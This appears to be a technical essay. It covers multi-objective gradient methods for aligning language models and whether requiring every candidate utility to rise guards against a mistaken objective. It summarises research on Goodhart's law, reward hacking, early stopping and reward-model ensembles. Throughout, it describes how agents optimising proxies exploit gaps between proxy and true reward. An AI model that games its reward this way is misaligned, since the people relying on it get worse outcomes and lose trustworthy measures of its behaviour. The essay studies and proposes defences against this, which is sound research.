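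In a large network, noise can also hide a conflict. Suppose two true gradients have length one and are exactly opposite, so no direction improves both utilities. If each estimate contains independent noise of length 10 spread over millions of dimensions, the two noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true gradients. The cosine between the estimates is then about −0.01, and MGDA finds a direction that appears to raise both utilities at a rate of about 7. That direction is almost entirely noise, and its true effect on either utility is close to zero.

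Averaging many noisy steps doesn't fully solve the problem, because the shortest vector is a biased estimate. On the pizza, suppose g_1 is always (1, 0), while a batch's estimate of g_2 is (0, 2) or (0, 0) with equal probability. These estimates average to the correct g_2, (0, 1), for which the true shortest vector is (0.5, 0.5). But the shortest vector is (0.8, 0.4) in the first case and zero in the second. The average move is therefore (0.4, 0.2), which adds twice as much pepperoni as mushrooms. A sum with fixed weights doesn't have this bias, since its weights don't depend on the noise.

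Hu and Yu describe two kinds of correction. Zhou and colleagues (2022) and Fernando and colleagues (2023) keep a running record of past gradients, which reduces the noise but includes information from states the agent has already left. Chen and colleagues (2023) and Xiao and colleagues (2023) use double sampling, which takes inner products between gradients from independent batches. In the pizza example, the true squared length of g_2 is 1. The squared length of the estimated g_2 averages 2, while the inner product of two independent estimates averages 1. These methods then adjust the weights a little at each step instead of solving for them from scratch.

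Neither correction guarantees that a given step raises every true utility. Hu and colleagues prove their theorem for exact gradients and leave the noisy case to future work.

### Language models

Developers often train language models to be both helpful and harmless. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model for each quality and then adjust the language model to raise the language model's scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a reward model.

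Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, applied MGDA to Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length (p = 1) or its squared length (p = 2) so that the smallest gradient doesn't dominate. They compared it with training on each quality alone, with Safe RLHF, which treats harmlessness as a constraint, and with Fast RL, which adjusts the weights on the rewards during training. These are the average scores on two sets of prompts, where higher is better:

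| Method | Helpful, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, HH-RLHF | Harmless, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
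| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

GAPO balances the two qualities best, though the scores come from the same reward models used to train it. GPT-4o, used as a separate judge, also rated GAPO with p = 1 highly on both.

GAPO's guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. To save memory, Li and colleagues calculated the weights from the gradients of the model's last layer only, so the direction might lower one objective when training updates the other layers too. The update rule in their appendix also applies the weights to the original losses. With two objectives and p = 1, the weights are always one half each, so that rule, taken literally, averages the two losses equally.

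MGDA's inner products take little computation compared with training, even for large models. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, argue that they make MGDA infeasible at that scale because they take about 10¹² operations with ten objectives and 10¹⁰ parameters. But training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so 10¹² operations would train a model of that size on only about 17 tokens. Calculating and storing ten separate gradients is more demanding, and storage alone takes 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number. With four objectives and smaller models, Vári-Kakas and colleagues found the computation for the inner products and weights negligible.

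PAMA, a method by He and Maghsudi, avoids computing separate gradients by choosing its weights using only each objective's advantage, which measures how much better an output scored than expected. It ignores negative advantages. They trained GPT-2 to write long and positive film reviews, GPT-2 XL to write long and funny answers, and LLaMA-2 7B to write long and harmless ones. PAMA did better overall than both a fixed weighted sum and MGDA-UB, an approximation to MGDA that needs less computation. MGDA-UB's scores fell during training on GPT-2 XL and swung widely on LLaMA-2.

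He and Maghsudi state that PAMA's direction improves every objective until it reaches a stationary point. But the same advantages can occur whether the objectives' gradients agree or conflict, so weights based on the advantages alone can't guarantee a direction that improves every objective.

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) combined CAGrad with DPO. Their method, RACO, starts from a weighted sum chosen by the user and limits how much each objective can contribute to the correction. Without this limit, CAGrad tended to overcorrect towards the objective with the lower weight. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B to write summaries that were both good and short, using about 93,000 pairs of summaries. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one.

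At the start of training, the two DPO gradients from such a pair are exactly opposite, but the other pairs can still provide a direction that improves both objectives. Let a be the average gradient from the pairs where the objectives agree, and b the average quality gradient from the pairs where they disagree. The quality gradient is 0.4a + 0.6b and the conciseness gradient is 0.4a − 0.6b. If a and b are perpendicular and equally long, the angle between the two gradients is about 113°. Weighting them equally gives 0.4a, which improves both objectives, but a weight of 0.8 on quality gives 0.4a + 0.36b, which makes conciseness worse.

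In experiments with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the two objectives, the weighted sum and AMoPO, another reward-free method, generally improved the favoured objective but worsened the other, while RACO improved both objectives. Across five choices of weights, RACO had the best set of trade-offs for both models.

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen and Gemma models to be helpful and harmless, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the time in each of the eight comparisons with other methods. With equal weights, it won more than half the time in five of the eight.

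RACO doesn't guarantee a common improving direction, because it uses values of c below 1 (between 0.4 and 0.8 in these experiments). With g_1 = (4, 1), g_2 = (−1, 1) and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted sum lowers u_2 at rate 2. RACO with c = 0.4 still lowers it at rate 0.21.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained models with DPO on four objectives: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the best answers in the dataset. For Gemma-2-2b, their method, MGDA-Decoupled, raised the overall net win rate (wins minus losses) by 2.3 percentage points over the starting model, and no other method had a statistically significant gain. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, MGDA-Decoupled raised the rate by 4.7 points, compared with 4.1 for MGDA with gradients scaled to length one.

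### Would a weighted sum do as well?

Two 2022 papers questioned whether these methods were worth using. Kurin and colleagues, in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding the losses and using standard regularisation matched or beat the specialised methods with less computation. They suggested that the specialised methods may help mainly by acting as regularisers. Xin and colleagues, in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, found that these methods offered no better trade-offs than well-tuned weighted sums of the losses.

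One reply is that some Pareto-optimal points don't maximise any weighted sum, so tuning the weights can't reach them. Li and colleagues cite *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) in support of this. Another is that tuning takes many training runs. Four objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 give 84 combinations in which every weight is positive, and each needs its own run. But someone who wants a particular trade-off can't rely on MGDA either, because it ends at whichever stationary point its path reaches.

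The results from 2025 and 2026 don't settle the question. Li and colleagues tested a version of GAPO that lets users weight the objectives. It usually beat a weighted sum of rewards when the weights were fairly balanced, but did slightly worse when they were 0.8 and 0.2. That version is itself a weighted sum, with fixed weights, of gradients rescaled to length one. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that equal weights with no tuning came close to MGDA-Decoupled, which led by 0.3 to 1.4 points in net win rate on each objective across the two models.

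RACO has the strongest evidence against the criticism, because Chen and colleagues ran it and the weighted sum with the same five sets of weights and compared the resulting trade-offs. But they chose RACO's setting c separately for different models, and the weighted sum has no equivalent setting. They also prove that RACO's limit points are stationary points of the user's weighted sum. If training ran to convergence with exact gradients, both methods would end at such points, so RACO's advantage must come from the path it takes or from which of these points it approaches.

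### Did every objective rise at every step?

A model can finish training with higher scores on every objective even if some updates lowered one of them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Safe RLHF improved both qualities on both sets of prompts, although it doesn't search for directions that improve both at once.

MGDA with gradients scaled to length one guarantees a common improving direction for the gradients it receives. Yet Gemma-2-2b's net win rate on truthfulness was 11.3% before this training and 11.0% after. The difference is too small to be meaningful, but it doesn't show that truthfulness rose throughout training either. The model trained with MGDA-Decoupled, which lacks the guarantee, scored higher than the starting model on all four objectives.

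The optimiser can also undo the guarantee. Vári-Kakas and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each coordinate of the update separately. On its first step, Adam changes every coordinate with a non-zero gradient by about the same amount. In the two-gradient example, it would turn UPGrad's direction (1.10, 1.84) into a multiple of (1, 1), which no longer raises u_2.

In the test with an attacker, Hu and colleagues checked the directions themselves by recording the slowest rate of improvement for the capped version of MGDA throughout training. It was often negative. The tighter the cap, the further below zero it fell and the more accurate the classifier became. One of the eleven gradients came from the attacker, so requiring a direction to satisfy all of them would have let the attacker block any direction that worked against it.

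## Does moving only in such directions protect against a mistaken objective?

A school that pays teachers for high test scores may get higher scores and worse teaching. Under Goodhart's law, pushing hard on a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for a goal, can lead to a worse result on the goal itself. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law to a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. An agent that requires every candidate utility to rise has several proxies instead of one. How much that helps depends on where the true utility's gradient lies relative to the candidates' gradients.

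### Which utilities the rule protects

A direction that improves every candidate utility also improves the true utility u_0, even if u_0 is missing from the agent's list, provided that its gradient satisfies g_0 = λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_k g_k, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. This condition places g_0 in the gradient cone. If the slowest candidate rises at rate m and the weights sum to S, u_0 rises at rate at least Sm. The agent doesn't need to know the weights for this guarantee to hold.

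This protection fails if g_0 lies outside the gradient cone. By Farkas' lemma, there is then a direction that lowers u_0 without lowering any candidate. If there is also a common improving direction, adding a small multiple of it to the first direction gives one that raises every candidate and still lowers u_0.

The distance from g_0 to the gradient cone limits how fast u_0 can fall. Let p be the point of the cone nearest to g_0, and let n = g_0 − p. If a unit vector v lowers no candidate, then p·v ≥ 0, so u_0 changes at the rate g_0·v = p·v + n·v ≥ n·v ≥ −|n|. The direction opposite to n lowers no candidate, and u_0 falls along it at exactly the rate |n|.

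More protection leaves the agent fewer permitted moves. If two gradients in the plane are 10° apart, the agent can choose from 170° of directions, but the protected gradients span only 10°. If they are 170° apart, the figures are reversed.

The protection is fragile when there are many dimensions. With fewer candidates than dimensions, the gradient cone has no volume, so the slightest error can put g_0 outside it. Extra dimensions make common improving directions easier to find, but they also add ways to harm utilities that the agent has overlooked. If g_0 is perpendicular to every candidate's gradient, half of all common improving directions lower u_0, because reversing the part of a direction that lies along g_0 changes none of the candidates' rates. The shortest vector w is safer than a random choice in this case because it is a mixture of the candidates' gradients, so moving along it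 leaves u_0 unchanged to first order.

That safety can disappear when resources are limited. Suppose the toppings and cheese on a pizza must weigh 200 grams in total. The candidates are the grams of pepperoni and the grams of mushrooms, but the friend also likes cheese, and their true utility is the sum of the square roots of the three weights. The agent keeps replacing cheese with equal amounts of the two toppings:

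| Pepperoni (g) | Mushrooms (g) | Cheese (g) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 160 | 21.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 24.1 |
| 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 24.5 |
| 90 | 90 | 20 | 23.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 20.0 |

Both candidates rise at every step, but the true utility peaks when the three weights are equal and ends below where it started. With the total held fixed, the true gradient is a combination of the candidates' gradients with non-negative coefficients while there is more cheese than either topping. When there is less cheese than either topping, both coefficients are negative, so every direction that improves both candidates lowers the true utility.

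In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a proxy that rises with some of the attributes people care about and leaves out the rest. They prove that if optimising this proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

A single proxy can fail even when it includes every attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a person who values 2a + b and a proxy that measures a + 2b. Giving up a unit of a for a unit of b raises the proxy and lowers the person's utility. The paper proves that if any point on the Pareto frontier is a catastrophe for the person, optimizing some proxy that rises with every attribute leads there.

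Requiring unanimity prevents this failure if the agent treats a and b as separate candidates. Every move it accepts, however long, raises both and therefore any utility that increases with both. The agent could still end at a terrible point on the frontier, but only if it started at a worse point.

### How hard the agent searches

A harmful direction matters only if the agent finds it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies models that learn by producing outputs and repeating those that earn high rewards. If the proxy reward and the true reward differ only on outputs the model almost never produces at first, training on either one gives similar behaviour.

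A stronger search is more likely to find options that the proxy overrates. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that an agent's loss from optimising a proxy depends partly on the proxy's largest overestimate of any option. If 1,000 options are equally good and the proxy's errors are independent standard normal variables, the highest-scoring option is typically overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations.

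Using several candidates reduces this problem if their errors differ, because an option must then score too high on all of them to be wrongly chosen. With two independent candidates and options ranked by the lower of their two scores, the top option typically has both scores at least 1.9 standard deviations too high. With five candidates the figure is 0.7, and with ten it is close to zero. But if all ten have the same errors, it is still 3.2.

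Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe if it maximises a fixed proxy. Avoiding this requires a proxy that contains a huge amount of information about the true reward. Their lower bound on that information is the product of two factors. One grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, and the other is one divided by the highest average chance that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome. If the factors are four bits and a million, the proxy needs at least four million bits.

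The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and Van Roy's team also analyse groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the requirement would often still be enormous. But they prove that limited optimisation of a suitable proxy can improve on the starting point, even when the proxy contains little information. Stopping when the candidate utility functions disagree is one way to limit optimisation.

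### Why a single proxy is rarely safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if some change raises one and lowers the other. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the robot and the owner never rank two choices in opposite orders.

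This changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.1 then scores 0.1 on the second proxy, while cleaning only the kitchen scores zero. The owner values the attic choice at 0.1 and the kitchen choice at 1.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the available policies include an open set, roughly one with some volume, hacking is impossible between two reward functions only in trivial cases, where both rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies, or only policies with almost no randomness.

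A reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If the gradients of two rewards are at an angle θ, one reward rises while the other falls along a share θ/π of directions, and in an open set of policies the agent can move a little way in any of them. The gradient cone of a single proxy is one ray, so using that proxy protects only rewards equivalent to it. Using a list of candidates protects every reward whose gradient lies in the cone they generate, but the agent has to reject moves that raise some candidates and lower others.

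Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward as evidence of hackability, even if training is unlikely to find that policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a solution to climate change. They also prove that, for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, every reward function has a non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy that cannot be hacked.

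In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues also consider the definition too restrictive. They define hacking as optimising a reasonable proxy in a way that leaves the true reward below that of a reference policy. An agent can avoid hacking in this sense even if some of its moves lower the true reward.

### Stopping when some possible reward would fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from the angle between a proxy and the true reward. They represent each policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy without randomness. With |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope has at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. Every reward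 is a linear function on the polytope, so only the part of its gradient that lies within those dimensions affects how it ranks policies.

In the interior of the polytope, an agent can move straight along the proxy's gradient, which raises the true reward if the two gradients are less than 90° apart. When the agent reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, and this may lower the true reward. With each turn, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of movement, and Goodhart's law becomes more likely to apply.

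Suppose the true reward's gradient is within an angle θ of the proxy's. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a move is safe for every such reward only if

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) ≥ sin θ × (length of the proxy's gradient).

This is the earlier condition for an uncertain gradient, with equality allowed. If the proxy's gradient has length one and θ is 30°, the proxy must rise by at least 0.5 per unit of movement. An agent could follow a face along which the proxy rises by 0.6 per unit, but would have to stop if it rose by only 0.3 along the next face, because continuing would lower a possible true reward by about 0.22 per unit.

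The agent stops at the first policy from which the next step would fall below the threshold. (The paper's pseudocode appears to have this inequality reversed.) With exact steepest ascent, it stops only when no feasible direction passes the test. Since the polytope is convex, every other policy lies in some feasible direction, and so is worse than the stopping point under at least one possible true reward within θ.

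Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They mixed pairs of random rewards to create proxies at different distances from the true reward, giving 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs without early stopping, and in none with it.

The rule also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type of environment, and losses varied widely within each type. In the randomly generated environments the median loss was about 0.1%, and in some runs stopping early increased the true reward. But about four runs in five had no drop to prevent, so stopping early could not help in those runs.

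These losses arise because the agent continues only if doing so would raise every reward within θ. When it stops, most of these rewards would still rise if it continued. The guarantee also depends on θ. Karwowski and colleagues note that the result can be as bad as ordinary optimisation if the true reward is farther from the proxy than the agent believes.

### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and assumes that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy across the situations that a reference policy visits. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over all the rewards that fit this assumption. These rewards all give the reference policy the same value, so the chosen policy also has the largest worst-case improvement over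 the reference policy.

A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so r = cos θ. Let a be the part of a change in behaviour that lies along the proxy, and b the part at a right angle to it. With the rewards on a common scale, Liu and colleagues' bound is

true improvement ≥ a cos θ − b sin θ.

The right-hand side is positive exactly when the change is less than 90° − θ from the proxy. This is Karwowski and colleagues' safety condition, except that the angles now depend on how often the reference policy visits each situation. Liu and colleagues used values of r from 0.3 to 0.9. At r = 0.3, improvement is guaranteed only for changes within about 17° of the proxy, and at r = 0.9, only for changes within about 64°. They searched for each value because there is no principled way to choose r.

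The method was tested on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game and language-model training. It had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward. The guarantee doesn't cover situations the reference policy never visits, because the rewards there could be arbitrarily bad.

One version of the method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It had the best worst-case results when the possible rewards used only those features, but its performance declined when the rewards included features absent from training. In the pandemic test, for example, the proxy left out political costs.

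*Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a guarantee from the size of the proxy's errors, without assuming anything about their direction. If the proxy is wrong by at most e at each of H steps, the true reward improves by at least the gain in the proxy minus 2He. Over 100 steps with errors of at most 0.01, any proxy gain above 2 therefore improves the true reward. The required gain grows with the number of steps, so it becomes hard to reach on long tasks.

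### Improving on a baseline under every model

An agent can also be unsure how its actions affect the world. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) look for a policy that does at least as well as a baseline under every plausible model of the environment. Each model is comparable to a candidate utility function because it assigns an expected return to every policy. If no policy guarantees an improvement, the agent keeps the baseline.

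In the paper's example, the baseline returns 2 under the first model and 1 under the second. One alternative returns 3 and 1, and another returns 2 and 2. Each alternative improves on the baseline under only one model, but choosing between them with a coin toss returns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, a gain of 0.5 under both.

A common test accepts a new policy only if its worst return is at least as high as the baseline's best. This test would reject the coin toss, whose worst return of 1.5 is below the baseline's best of 2. It would even reject the baseline itself, whose worst return is 1. Petrik and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the two policies under the same model each time.

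Petrik and colleagues' problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case. It becomes tractable if the agent knows exactly what happens under the baseline. They assume this as an approximation, reasoning that most of the data usually comes from running the baseline.

### Pessimism over several reward models

Developers of language models often train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of doing so are limits or approximations of one formula:

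combined score = −β ln(average of e^(−score/β)).

This gives the average score when β is very large and the lowest score as β approaches zero. In between, it is close to the average minus the variance divided by 2β, and exactly that if the scores are normally distributed.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the others give it −2:

| β | Combined score | Average minus variance/2β |
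|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.2 | −1.68 | −5.91 |

With β = 0.2, the variance rule gives a score far below that of any model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, where finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate.

None of these rules requires unanimity among the reward models, so training can continue after they start to disagree. However, raising the average or the lowest score can lower other scores.

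*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) helps explain why averaging reward models works. It proves that gains from training on a proxy carry over to the true reward if the two rewards are close enough on the model's initial outputs. Averaging several reward models can bring the proxy closer to the true reward by cancelling errors that differ between them.

Moving only in directions that improve every candidate utility function can't cancel errors that all the candidates share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that using different models or random seeds doesn't guarantee different errors once optimisation begins. It cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to its error, partly because its members came from the same language model. Hahami and colleagues mention a related finding, that the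 lowest score can be a worse guide than the average if the ensemble is small or its members are too similar. In Liu and colleagues' language-model test, an ensemble gave only a limited improvement in true reward.

Similar reward models have gradients that point in similar directions, so it is easy to find moves that increase all their rewards. But the cone generated by those gradients is narrow, so few other utilities are guaranteed to improve as well. Adding more copies of the same model gives an agent almost no extra protection against a mistaken objective.

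### One opponent can block every change

If two candidate utility functions have opposite gradients, no direction improves both. In one debate about powerful AI, someone proposed building it only if everyone would prefer the result to a world without it. A critic imagined a fanatic who considers any powerful AI that fails to punish heretics worse than no AI, and a heretic who refuses to be punished. Among billions of people, one such pair would be enough to rule out every powerful AI.

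A defender of the rule replied that most opponents can reach a deal. Suppose an AI can make 20 cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic, and each cake given to a heretic is as bad for the fanatic as losing a cake. If the fanatic gets 11 cakes and each heretic gets one, the fanatic gains the equivalent of 11 − 9 = 2 cakes, and everyone is better off.

The deal fails only if both sides refuse compensation. Suppose the first coordinate is punishment and the second is something else the heretic values, with gradients of (1, 0) for the fanatic and (−1, 5) for the heretic. The direction (1, 1) raises both utilities. If no amount of anything else would compensate the heretic for punishment, the heretic's gradient becomes (−1, 0) and no direction raises both. The defender suggested that few such views would survive careful reflection, but the critic's objection required only one pair whose views did.

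A single uncertain agent can drop a candidate it considers implausible. This makes some moves acceptable again but removes the protection that candidate provided. In the diet example, dropping the third utility makes a quarter of all directions acceptable, but all of them make the pizza worse if the friend is on a diet.

### The starting point has a privilege

All these guarantees compare the outcome with a baseline, and a safe improvement on a bad baseline may still leave a bad outcome. For example, if ten people each care only about their own share of the money, requiring unanimity blocks any redistribution, whether one person starts with all of it or everyone starts with an equal share.

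For a single agent unsure of its own objective, keeping the baseline doesn't favour one person over another. It can be reasonable if people have lived with the baseline long enough to know its effects. But the baseline may be poor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a reference policy to correct a proxy during training. It proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the corrected proxy does at least as well as the reference, which is a weak guarantee if the reference is poor.

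The baseline should also include what happens if the agent does nothing. Suppose a tank leaks ten litres an hour and a patch would reduce this to four. Patching the leak and leaving it alone are both losses compared with the current water level, but patching saves six litres an hour compared with doing nothing. Petrik and colleagues' method handles such cases because its baseline is a policy that continues over time, rather than the state at one moment.

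### Vetoes on single steps

An agent that judges each offer separately can reject a package that would improve every candidate utility function. In the earlier example, one change raised u_1 by 3 and lowered u_2 by 1, and another lowered u_1 by 1 and raised u_2 by 3. The agent would reject either change alone, even though the two together raise both utilities by 2. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* makes this kind of objection to committees whose members can veto any trade.

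The usual reply is that only a veto that judges each offer separately has this flaw. If the agent knows that both offers are coming, it can compare whole plans and commit to accepting both. If the second offer arrives only with probability q, this plan changes the expected value of u_1 by 3 − q and that of u_2 by 3q − 1, so it still improves both when q is above 1/3.

The plan needs a binding commitment, because the second change lowers u_1 and the agent would otherwise reject it when it arrived. The plan also weakens the protection: if the second change never becomes available, the agent has lowered u_2 and might not be able to undo it. An agent that never risks a loss under any candidate would have to wait until it could make both changes together.

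### Safe steps and unsafe journeys

In the cheese example, every step satisfied the rule, but together the steps made the pizza worse. Following the rule protected the true utility only until cheese became scarce. Any number of steps is safe if the true gradient stays inside the gradient cone throughout, but an agent that checks only its candidates can't tell when the true gradient leaves the cone.

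Smaller steps don't solve this, because the error is in the list of candidate utility functions, not in the first-order approximation. The agent needs new information about the true utility as it moves. Marklund and colleagues suggest learning people's preferences during deployment as one possible remedy.

Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure based on their stopping rule. When the next step might lower some possible reward, the agent requests a better estimate of the true reward and a smaller bound on the angle between the two. It then continues if the step passes the new test. They prove that the procedure eventually reaches the best policy for the true reward if every bound is correct and the bounds shrink to zero.
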